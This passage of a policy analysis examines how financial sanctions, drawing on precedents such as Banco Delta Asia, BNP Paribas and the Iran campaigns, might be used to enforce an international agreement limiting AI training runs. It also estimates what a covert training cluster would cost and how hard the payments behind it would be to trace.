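A weak bank may fail before a proposed rule takes effect. After FinCEN proposed to exclude the Latvian bank ABLV in 2018, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within ten days the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, according to EnterpriseAM.

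The best-known case is Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. In September 2005 FinCEN accused it of helping North Korea launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. Macau's government took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, though the United States had not ordered the freeze. The Section 311 rule did not become final until March 2007, and by then banks in several other countries had also closed North Korean accounts because they feared similar action.

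The pressure mattered to North Korea, which boycotted nuclear talks over the frozen money. But it did not stop the nuclear programme, and the country conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

The US government found the measure harder to undo than to impose. In 2007 it agreed to the return of the $25 million, but commercial banks refused to handle the money, which finally moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank. FinCEN did not lift the rule against Banco Delta Asia until 2020. If a laboratory agreed to stop a training run in return for access to its accounts, the US government might likewise be unable to persuade private banks to accept the laboratory as a customer again.

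Banque Misr's branches stayed open after the August proposal. They had a large state-owned parent and the support of two central banks, whereas Banco Delta Asia was a small family-controlled bank. A proposal against one of China's biggest banks would carry a different risk, because a run there could damage the US banks that deal with it.

### How fines make threats credible

A threat to close accounts works only if banks believe it, and fines for past violations give them a reason to. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. It had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned clients, mostly in Sudan but also in Iran and Cuba. Employees had removed clients' names from payment messages to hide them from banks in New York.

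The US authorities imposed the penalty despite the French government's protests. Other banks could conclude that neither size nor a friendly government would protect them. In the earlier decision rule, the case raised p, the extra risk a bank sees in keeping a sanctioned customer.

The BNP Paribas case is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off a large bank. New York's financial regulator suspended part of the bank's dollar clearing, but only for certain lines of business and for one year, with several months' notice. The US authorities wanted to punish the bank without destroying it, and a bank of similar size might expect the same restraint.

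The fine also depended on a US link, which existed because BNP Paribas had sent the payments through New York. Washington could not fine a bank that handled only dirhams on those grounds. It would have to close or restrict the bank's accounts instead, and the BNP Paribas fine is little evidence of whether it would do so.

### Secondary tariffs

The United States can also threaten a country's access to its goods market with a secondary tariff, an extra tax on imports from a country that trades with a target. In March 2025 Trump authorised a 25 percent tariff on goods from countries that bought Venezuelan oil, and that August he added 25 percentage points to tariffs on Indian goods because India was importing Russian oil.

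Tariffs can put pressure on a government even when the violator's banks, like China's small regional ones, do little dollar business.

However, tariffs are hard to aim, so they would hurt people who had no say in which customers a bank keeps. Suppose a country sells $40 billion of goods a year to the United States. If trade did not change, a 25 percent tariff would collect $10 billion a year from US importers. The importers would pass some of this on to American customers, and foreign shirt-makers would bear some of it through lower prices and fewer orders.

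Tariffs also need a separate legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise them, although the president can still use it to block assets and restrict financial transactions. The sanctions act signed in September 2026 includes secondary tariffs, but a tariff to enforce an AI agreement would need a statute that covered breaches of that agreement.

### What an AI-specific law would need

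The existing measures don't fit AI violators neatly. Section 311 deals with money laundering, and buying chips for a forbidden training run is not laundering in itself. Hiding payments for a laboratory already under sanctions could be laundering, so FinCEN would probably have to wait for OFAC to list the laboratory on other grounds before using Section 311. The United States has sanctions for cyberattacks, and it used sanctions over stolen trade secrets in October 2026, but a laboratory can break a compute limit without doing either.

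Congress has adapted Section 311 before. One later law gives FinCEN a similar power over Russian money laundering. FinCEN invoked it in October 2026 to propose restricting transfers involving the A7 payment network, according to Legal 500. Another law covers money laundering linked to opioids. In June 2025 the Treasury used it to restrict three Mexican financial firms by order, without a prior comment period.

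A version for AI might contain these provisions:

1. The Treasury may list a foreign person who knowingly trains a system above the agreement's limit, hides chips that the agreement requires it to declare, or refuses an inspection for more than 14 days. It may penalise a foreign supplier or bank only for knowingly carrying out significant dealings with that person after a public notice.
2. A 60-day restriction requires reasonable grounds and at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as satellite images and chip sales records. An inspectors' report that a laboratory has refused them entry is enough on its own. A longer restriction requires clear and convincing evidence and a review by independent technical experts.
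3. A standing licence permits inspections, reports of accidents, the protection of model weights from theft, the safe shutdown of equipment, and safety research that gives the violator no additional compute.
4. The Treasury must delist the violator within 30 days after inspectors confirm that the forbidden activity has stopped and that the chips are under monitoring. The president may delay this only by giving Congress written reasons.

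The first provision is meant to protect third parties that could not have known they were helping to break the agreement. Few banks could recognise the chip purchase that took a cluster over the monitoring threshold, so it would be unfair to penalise a bank for a payment it made before the notice.

The evidence rules are a compromise between speed and accuracy. A false accusation could damage a lawful laboratory and make other governments less willing to enforce the agreement, but a full investigation might outlast the training run. A temporary restriction lets the Treasury act within weeks, though it could still do lasting harm, as the withdrawals by ABLV's depositors showed. The government might therefore restrict the laboratory's suppliers first, and its banks only after the expert review.

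Without the third provision, an American engineer who helped a listed laboratory stop thieves from copying a dangerous model could be breaking the law. OFAC can already issue licences for such work, but it can also withdraw them. In August 2026 it suspended licences for academic exchanges with Iran and for personal remittances to Iranians, according to Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), and in September it adopted a policy of normally refusing new licence requests. Writing the licence into the statute would make it harder to withdraw in an unrelated dispute. Officials would still have to decide which research counted as safety work, and a laboratory might use joint research to improve the system it was not supposed to build.

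Delisting is the hardest provision to write. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* describes the goal of sanctions as "a positive change in behavior", but under the usual petition process OFAC decides whether the change is good enough. A fixed test would give the violator a clearer reason to comply. But if a laboratory has already finished training a model in breach of the agreement, inspectors can't confirm that it has deleted every copy. A test that required deletion might therefore be impossible to pass, but without that requirement the laboratory could be delisted and keep the model.

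One answer would be to lift the restrictions on banks and suppliers once the chips were monitored, but keep the laboratory on the list until it accepted limits on how it used the model. The Treasury might then have to write to individual banks, assuring them they could deal with the suppliers again.

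## Finding the payments behind an AI programme

To use any of these measures, officials would first have to work out what the violator is buying and who receives the money. A large AI programme makes only a few kinds of payment, but some are much easier to find than others.

| Cost | Who receives the money | Usual currency | Who could see or stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Server makers and distributors, or a chain of resellers if the chips are smuggled | Dollars, or renminbi for Chinese chips | The buyer's bank, the seller's correspondent bank, the cargo insurer |
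| Construction and cooling | Local builders and foreign equipment makers | Local currency, with dollars or euros for imports | Local banks, the project's lenders and insurers |
| Electricity | A local utility | Local currency | A local bank, usually beyond US reach |
| Rented cloud compute | A data-centre operator, often abroad | Dollars or the operator's currency | The operator and its bank |
| Staff | Engineers and researchers | Local currency | A local bank, or a foreign employee's bank |
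| Loans and leases | Banks, leasing companies and bondholders | Renminbi in China, often dollars elsewhere | The lender, and any bank that shares the loan |

Hardware purchases are the obvious place to look. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that chips, servers and networking made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing several leading models, staff 29 to 49 percent, and electricity 2 to 6 percent. Those estimates spread the price of the hardware over several years, so a laboratory building its first cluster would spend an even larger share on it at the start.

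Banks often know little about what a payment is for, because the payment message doesn't have to mention AI chips. A bank learns more if it issues a letter of credit, because it checks the shipping documents before it pays. It learns most when it lends against the equipment, since it will want to know what the servers are worth and where they are.

China's central bank keeps a registry of equipment that borrowers have pledged to lenders. Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes filings for up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, though some equipment may appear in more than one deal. The borrowers had links to the family and associates of Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In one deal, an arm of the state-backed aviation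 and defence group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to a company that rents out computing power. In April 2026 another company in the network pledged 252 computing modules to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan. The filings do not show that any of these chips were banned from China, or how they got there.

A lender with a large dollar business is a good target for secondary sanctions because it earns little from each loan. If Ping An Bank makes 2 percent a year on its $70 million, it earns only $1.4 million a year. But the lender may have paid out the money long before any sanctions. Even if it demands repayment, the borrower can keep the servers running while the two sides argue.

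Insurers could also help investigators. Lenders normally require insurance on a data centre, and insurers pass part of a large risk to reinsurers, many of them in Europe. A violator that builds without loans or insurance avoids all of these firms, but it must bear the loss itself if the building burns down.

### A start-up and a state programme

How many of these payments Washington can reach depends on who runs the programme. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has a lot of foreign exposure. It rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, so it has regular bills abroad. Many of the companies it could rent from need both dollars and American chips.

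A start-up like this also has investors who expect to sell their shares, often through a listing in Hong Kong or New York. Blocking sanctions would make a listing very difficult, stop American funds from investing and make other foreign funds nervous.

Suppose a Chinese ministry runs the programme instead. It buys Huawei chips with renminbi, borrows from a state bank and takes power from the state grid. No payment leaves China, and Huawei has worked under US restrictions for years, so dollar leverage over this programme may be close to zero.

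Washington would still have some leverage over the Japanese, Dutch and South Korean firms that sell machines, materials and spare parts to Chinese chip factories, because those firms need dollars. But a factory that already has its machines can keep running them for a while, so this pressure would mostly limit how many chips the ministry could get in later years.

Most programmes would fall between the start-up and the ministry, and sanctions could move them closer to the ministry. Moonshot already plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. A person cited by The Business Times says computing capacity in China could not currently replace what Moonshot rents abroad. A ministry might have less trouble with that shortage because it could take capacity from private companies.

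### What sanctions add to the Entity List

The United States already restricts many Chinese technology companies through the Entity List, an export control run by the Commerce Department. A listed company needs a licence to receive goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department usually refuses. The list limits what a company can buy, whereas financial sanctions can bar others from dealing with it at all, as the table shows for a hypothetical foreign laboratory.

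| What the laboratory wants to do | On the Entity List only | Under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy advanced Nvidia chips | Needs a licence, normally refused | Forbidden without permission from OFAC |
| Pay a Malaysian builder in dollars through New York | Usually allowed | The New York bank must freeze the payment |
| Hire an American engineer | Usually allowed, within other export rules | Forbidden |
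| Sell shares to an American fund | Allowed, unless investment rules forbid it | Forbidden |
| Borrow renminbi from a Chinese bank | Allowed | Allowed, but the bank may face secondary sanctions |

Export law bars banks from financing a shipment when they know that someone has broken the export rules, and in 2024 the Commerce Department urged banks to check their customers against its lists. But the department cannot close a foreign bank's US accounts. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and many banks have continued to serve it.

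Blocking sanctions also cover any company that is at least half owned by blocked parties, even if OFAC has never named it. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the case of Extreme Networks, a US company that sold equipment to a Russian missile maker between 2018 and 2022. OFAC did not list the missile maker by name until 2022, but it had already blocked the missile maker's majority owner. Extreme agreed in October 2026 to settle for $1.53 million. A laboratory under sanctions therefore couldn't escape them simply by setting up a subsidiary to buy its servers.

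The Entity List has the advantage of controlling the chips directly. Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates on 23 November 2026 over concerns that they had diverted AI chips to China. It did not apply the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the controls to many foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing, since most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia and AMD chips wherever they are made. McGuire's conclusion therefore seems too strong, although the omission may leave a gap for less powerful chips.

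### Limits on American investment

Outbound-investment rules are meant to stop American money from reaching an AI programme. Since January 2025, US persons have had to report some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and to avoid others. The rules cover shares, loans that can turn into shares, and new ventures in China, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

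In October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning investment in most Chinese AI companies. The proposal would also cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the former Maduro government of Venezuela, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). The Treasury could fine an investor up to twice the value of the deal and force them to sell. It must issue final rules by mid-March 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026).

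These rules would hurt a start-up that relied on American venture capital, but would matter much less to a violator with other sources of money. They bind only Americans, though Americans must also restrain the foreign companies they control. If a Californian fund has to withdraw, a Gulf sovereign fund can replace it. The proposal also has an exception for bank lending, so it might not cover an ordinary loan to buy servers.

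### Payment trails in chip-smuggling cases

US Commerce Department guidance from May 2025 tells sellers of AI chips to be careful with a buyer that has no record of purchasing them before October 2022, gives a residential address, or cannot show that its data centre has enough power and cooling. Earlier joint alerts from the department and FinCEN describe suspicious payments, such as money coming from a country or company that does not appear in the sales documents, or a customer changing the payment route at the last minute.

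Prosecutors have found this kind of mismatch in several cases:

- In August 2025 they charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in California. ALX had sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies did not appear to have paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million.
- Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025. His scheme involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and he and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that started in China.
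- A November 2025 indictment in Florida describes a firm called Janford Realtor, which dealt in chips and never sold any real estate. Prosecutors traced almost $3.9 million in transfers from China to the scheme.

In all three cases, the money went to sellers in the United States, so American banks had records of it. The banks could see who had paid, but they usually didn't have the export papers naming the chips' intended recipient. Someone had to compare the two sets of records, which generally happened after chips had left the country.

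A careful violator would buy abroad instead. A well-known company in Singapore could pay the server maker in dollars, then resell the servers to the violator for renminbi. The first payment would look like ordinary business, and no US bank would handle the second.

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China. The company denies it, and its chief executive says inspections by US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to finanzen.at's *The Justice Department Is Investigating the Company* (2026). It added Megaspeed to the Entity List 18 months after that request.

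Prosecutors can also bring a separate case against a firm for lying to its bank. In November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to deceive banks about its business with Iran, along with other charges, but acquitted it of racketeering (City News Service, *Daily Buzz*, 2026). Huawei said the charges it was convicted on lacked legal merit. The verdict came nearly eight years after prosecutors first announced charges in January 2019, so a violator would have little reason to fear a quick verdict.

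### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

The nearest precedent for sanctioning an AI company's investor came on 19 October 2026, when the US State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had founded Zhisuan in 2023 to develop software for training AI models. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen trade secrets from Google about its AI chips and systems.

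The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of US trade secrets, and those who give such a theft significant support. The president must choose at least five penalties from a list, according to JD Supra. The penalties for these companies include a freeze on US assets, limits on banking transactions under US jurisdiction and a ban on significant American investment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

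The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. It also says it had no warning and is trying to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication", according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The department has not accused MiraclePlus of taking Google's files. Bank records and share registers should make it fairly simple to check whether the investment happened, so publishing that evidence would help settle the dispute.

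In August 2026 the judge in Ding's criminal case acquitted him of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. His theft convictions stood, and he received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

The treatment of MiraclePlus is the most important part for an AI agreement. The United States penalised a Chinese investor over money it allegedly gave to another Chinese company, and the legal basis did not require the investment to pass through New York. Other investors now have reason to ask what a founder brought from a previous employer. They may also avoid lawful start-ups, because seed investors put small sums into many companies and can't investigate each one closely. MiraclePlus has backed SiliconFlow and AgiBot, which are both considering listings in Hong Kong. A bank working on either listing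 would have to check how a blocked shareholder affects the sale.

The Treasury has allowed most dealings with MiraclePlus to wind down until 19 January 2027, but that permission does not cover Zhisuan.

Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the sanctions severely harmed the "legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese businesses. The ministry said China's progress in AI came from its own research, not stolen secrets, and promised "necessary measures". A week later, the ministry published draft rules that would let it bar foreign companies from investing in or trading with China if they infringed Chinese trade secrets and threatened national interests. Steptoe notes that the ministry could act before any harm occurred. Comments on the draft closed on 24 November.

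### Threats over model copying

In July 2026 the US Treasury threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories for copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies often distil their own models, but most forbid customers to use the method to build a rival.

PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over 'IP Theft' by Chinese AI Labs* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first raised the idea in a television interview on 21 July. The next day he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for large-scale covert copying that amounted to theft, according to Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026). Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

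The House of Representatives was already considering a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models and to consider putting them on the Entity List or using emergency powers against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection. Critics say it relies too much on whether someone broke a company's terms of service, which the company can change whenever it likes. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. An AI agreement would face the same problem if its sanctions depended on accusations from the violator's competitors.

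The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A newer bill, introduced in October, relies on voluntary standards for detecting the practice (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). As of late November, Washington appears not to have sanctioned any laboratory for model copying. The Commerce Department did put Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, on the Entity List (IBTimes UK, *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal*, 2026).

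Tracing payments would be a poor way to catch model copying, because copying costs so little. Anthropic says it has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected copying by Chinese developers. If each exchange cost five cents, which is only a guess, the total would be about $10 million, and the copiers could spread that over thousands of false accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI can block the accounts directly. A person cited by The Business Times says the two companies' safeguards have already helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

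### The cost of a covert 100-megawatt cluster

A large cluster requires much bigger payments. Suppose a violator wants to secretly build a 100-megawatt one. A server with eight H100-generation chips draws about 10 kilowatts, and cooling and networking add perhaps a quarter, so the site could run about 8,000 servers.

In the deal that AVIC's subsidiary financed, each server cost about $445,000. At that price, 8,000 servers would cost nearly $3.6 billion. At the ordinary 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips would cost $2 billion, and the rest of the site perhaps another $1 billion. Newer chips would make the project more expensive. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres cost $50 to $60 billion, which works out at $5 to $6 billion for 100 megawatts.

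Take $3 billion as a fairly low estimate. The suspected Iranian money at Banque Misr's UAE branches, $1.8 billion over 30 months, averaged $60 million a month. A channel of that size would need

$3,000 million ÷ $60 million a month = 50 months

to pay for the cluster. At $5 billion it would need 83 months.

This is only a rough guide to scale, because the violator could make the payments much faster. With ten such channels it would need only five months, and FinCEN's figure covers just the suspected payments it found at one bank. The violator could also pay for construction and power at home and make foreign payments only for the chips. If a leasing company bought the servers, the violator could spread $3 billion over three years and pay about $83 million a month before interest. It might also have bought the chips before the agreement existed.

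The project would also be hard to spot by its cost alone. According to City News Service, JPMorgan expects five large American companies to spend more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, and the project's $3 billion is about 0.2 percent of that.

Breaking the training limit could cost far less. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the 64,000 chips in this cluster would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 11 hours. About 240 chips, costing $7.5 million at 2025 prices, could do it in four months. A channel like the one at Banque Misr could move that much money in four days. Payment monitoring might therefore help find a project that could compete with the leading laboratories, but it would miss many smaller breaches, which would have to be found through inspections and chip records.

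### Whether financial pressure works fast enough

Banks can react to a threat within days, but governments usually take much longer to make one. US prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and the sanctions on Zhisuan came 31 months later. The State Department first used the law behind those sanctions in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools, when the law had been in force for more than three years (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). Changing a targeted government's policy can take even longer. More than three years passed between the US banking sanctions of 2010 and Iran's interim nuclear deal.

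AI development moves faster than the sanctions process. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace, a laboratory could release five more models in the time between Ding's indictment and the sanctions.

Cutting off rented compute may be the quickest way to slow a company down. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centres. Within a week, The Business Times reported, citing an anonymous source, that Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost that access entirely. The real delay could be shorter, especially if the company finds other providers. Blocking sanctions could have a similar effect, because a cloud company that fears losing its bank accounts can end a contract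 at once.

Governments could also map the main suppliers, lenders and cloud companies before anyone broke the agreement. With a law allowing 60-day restrictions already in place, that might reduce the delay from years to weeks. A few weeks could still be too long for the 240-chip run, which would need only four months and might be well under way before anyone noticed it.

Even sanctions imposed after a model is trained could limit its use. A company that wants millions of customers has to keep paying for chips and power to run the model, and it needs banks to collect its revenue. Sanctions would make little difference to a government that wanted the same model for a small military unit and could run it on servers it already owned.

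## What the Iran campaigns achieved, 2012 to 2026

The United States has pressed foreign banks and companies to drop Iran for longer than it has pressed them over almost any other country. It has sometimes had European support and sometimes acted against European wishes, and in 2026 it added a war and a naval blockade. The results look very different depending on whether they are measured by third-party compliance, Iran's income or its nuclear policy. In 2019 most foreign refiners stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran responded by enriching more uranium.

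### The oil and bank sanctions of 2012

Congress passed its first law threatening foreign companies with penalties over Iran in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Sanctions on Iran*. The law covered companies that helped develop the country's oil. It did not deter Total, a French oil company, from signing a contract for an Iranian gas field in 1997, and the Clinton administration waived the penalties in 1998.

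A US law signed on 31 December 2011 targeted payments to Iran. Iran's central bank collected the country's oil money through accounts at foreign banks, so a refiner in Seoul or Mumbai needed a bank that would deal with the central bank. Under the law, any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction with the central bank risked having its US accounts closed or restricted.

If every buyer had stopped at once, oil prices would have jumped. Congress therefore applied the penalties for oil payments only while other producers could supply enough, and it offered an exception to countries that "significantly reduced" their purchases. An exception protected a country's banks for 180 days, and the country then had to show a further cut. The law did not say how big the cut had to be, but several senators proposed 18 percent. A country that started at 300,000 barrels a day and cut by 18 percent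 every 180 days would be buying about 136,000 after two years.

Twenty countries received exceptions in 2012. The rule gave each government a reason to restrain its own refiners, because careless buying by a few of them could expose all the country's banks to sanctions. Clayton and colleagues recommend a similar approach when a hegemon can threaten banks but wants to change the behaviour of other firms.

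The European Union went further and banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012. Its members had bought about 600,000 barrels a day, roughly a quarter of Iran's exports. The EU also stopped European insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. Those insurers covered most of the world's tankers, so Asian buyers also struggled to insure their shipments. Japan's government had to offer up to $7.6 billion of cover per tanker to keep its imports going. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about thirty Iranian banks because an EU regulation required it.

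From February 2013, another rule kept much of the money from Iran's remaining oil sales outside the country. A buyer's bank stayed protected from sanctions only if it held Iran's money in an account in the buyer's own country, usually called an escrow account. If a South Korean refiner bought $1 billion of crude and Iran bought $400 million of South Korean goods, the other $600 million would stay in Seoul. Iran could later spend it on more South Korean goods, or on food and medicine, but could not bring it home.

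Foreign banks held most of these funds and refused to release them because they feared US penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026). By 2015 the total had reached about $100 billion. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use only around half of that, since it had committed some to projects with China and lent some to Iranian companies that could not repay it.

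| Period | Iran's oil exports, barrels a day | Exports to China, barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 million | 550,000 |
| Interim nuclear deal, 2014 to 2016 | 1.06 million | 410,000 |
| May 2018, when the US left the nuclear deal | 2.45 million | 700,000 |
| October 2018 | 1.6 million | 838,000 |
| December 2021 | 1.1 million | 600,000 |

The last row is the least certain, because by then many tankers were hiding their movements. Its total includes about 400,000 barrels a day that went to unknown or minor buyers. Some of that oil may have ended up in China, in which case the China figure is too low.

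Third parties mostly complied in this first campaign, and Iran's income fell sharply. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Iran's oil and gas export revenue dropped from $118 billion in fiscal year 2011–12 to $63 billion the next year. Iran couldn't spend all of that $63 billion, because part of it was stuck abroad.

### Bank of Kunlun

The United States carried out its threat against one Chinese bank, Bank of Kunlun. It was a small lender controlled by China National Petroleum Corporation, the country's biggest oil company. In July 2012 the Treasury barred it from US correspondent accounts, alleging that it had provided hundreds of millions of dollars in services to Iranian banks already under sanctions.

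China protested, but the outcome suited both governments. The United States had punished a Chinese bank without disturbing a large one, and China still had a bank that could handle Iranian oil payments. Because that bank had already lost its dollar access, the Treasury had little left to threaten it with. In the earlier decision rule, D had fallen to zero, so any profit from Iran made the business worthwhile.

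As new US sanctions approached in late 2018, Kunlun stopped taking much of its Iranian business, presumably to protect its owner, an oil company that still had a lot to lose. A violator's government could avoid that weakness by choosing a bank whose owner had no foreign business. An AI programme with only a few large bills might need no other bank.

### What Iran gave up in 2013

Iran signed an interim nuclear deal in November 2013, almost 23 months after the central bank law and 17 months after the European embargo took effect. It stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent, a level much closer to weapons grade than the fuel most power stations use, and stopped installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its trapped money in instalments over six months, and its remaining customers could keep buying oil at their existing level.

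The sanctions probably contributed to Iran's decision to accept the full nuclear deal of 2015. Katzman (2020), a Middle East specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded that they did, but judged that they had arguably not changed Iran's core aims, such as supporting armed groups in the region and developing missiles.

In 2013 Iranians also elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the dispute, and the United States signalled that it could accept some enrichment in Iran. The sanctions gave Rouhani more to gain from a deal, but they might have achieved little if Washington had insisted on no enrichment at all.

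Meanwhile, Iran had gone from fewer than 9,000 installed centrifuges at the end of 2011 to about 19,000 when it signed the interim deal 23 months later. The pressure that brought Iran to an agreement did not slow the programme much during the negotiations. This limitation would matter more for an AI agreement, since a violator could complete several training runs in 23 months.

### The US campaign of 2018

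President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. His administration gave companies up to 180 days to end their business with Iran. On 5 November it restored the last of the old sanctions and listed more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft.

European governments wanted their companies to stay in Iran, so they updated a law barring them from obeying the US sanctions and later set up a payment channel called INSTEX. Most large companies left anyway. Total, which had signed another Iranian gas contract in 2017, announced in May 2018 that it would withdraw unless Washington gave it a waiver. It did not get one. Total had spent less than €40 million on the project, but it had over $10 billion invested in the United States, and US banks took part in more than 90 percent of the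 company's financing.

Total had defied US law twenty years earlier, and Washington had excused it. After the BNP Paribas fine, Total had good reason to doubt that the French government could protect it. That November, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, this time without any EU law requiring it.

Many of Iran's oil customers left just as quickly. Iran's oil exports fell by about a third between May and October 2018, before the oil sanctions took effect. The Trump administration then gave eight buyers six-month exceptions: China, Greece, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. It refused to renew them in May 2019, and by the end of that year most estimates put Iran's exports below 500,000 barrels a day.

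So Washington cut Iran's oil sales further on its own than it had with European help in 2012. But the sanctions had the opposite effect on Iran's nuclear policy from the one Washington wanted. Iran began breaking the 2015 nuclear deal's limits in mid-2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to that level. Iran may have done some of this to have something to trade away in a new agreement, but none was reached.

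### China's private refiners

Iran recovered much of its income because it found buyers with little need for dollars. China's three big state oil companies have extensive ties to Western banks and avoid Iranian crude, according to 信報財經新聞's *美國難阻中國「茶壺」煉油廠購買伊朗石油* (2026). The main buyers are private refineries known as teapots, many of them in Shandong province. They turn discounted Iranian oil into petrol and diesel for Chinese drivers. Many do almost no business abroad, and outside observers think they pay mostly in renminbi or cryptocurrency.

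Like the regional bank in the earlier example, these refineries would lose little if they were cut off from the dollar, and they save money on every barrel of Iranian oil. Their buying also suits the Chinese government because Iran supplies relatively cheap oil (Ayres, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *China-Iran Fact Sheet*). By 2024 China was taking about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

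Sanctions cost Iran money even when its oil sells, because it sells at a discount. If Iran exports 1.5 million barrels a day, every dollar off the price costs it about $550 million a year. A $10 discount would cost it around $5.5 billion a year, much less than it lost in 2012.

Some critics blame the recovery on weak enforcement under President Biden. He kept Trump's sanctions and sanctioned hundreds more people and companies, but he had reasons to avoid a confrontation over oil, including high petrol prices. In April 2024 he signed two new laws against the trade. Iran's petroleum exports still reportedly reached new highs that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* (2024).

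Trump's return to office in 2025 tested that explanation. His second administration has sanctioned more than 1,100 Iran-related targets, but Iran still earned $48 billion from crude oil and condensate (a very light oil) in 2025, according to US government estimates in Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*. Sanctioning more targets was not enough to cut off Iran's oil income. The US has not sanctioned a large Chinese bank, so it is still unknown whether that would have worked better.

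The Congressional Research Service (2024) suggested that Chinese buyers may have decided the savings were worth the risk. Meizlish (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, wants the Treasury to deter them by sanctioning bigger targets. He argues that sanctioning Wanda Holdings Group, a Chinese conglomerate with state-owned business partners, would do more than sanctioning another small refinery. This is plausible because a conglomerate has more to lose, but sanctioning one would also give China a stronger reason to retaliate.

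### War, blockade and Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, but the US Navy began blockading Iranian shipping the same month.

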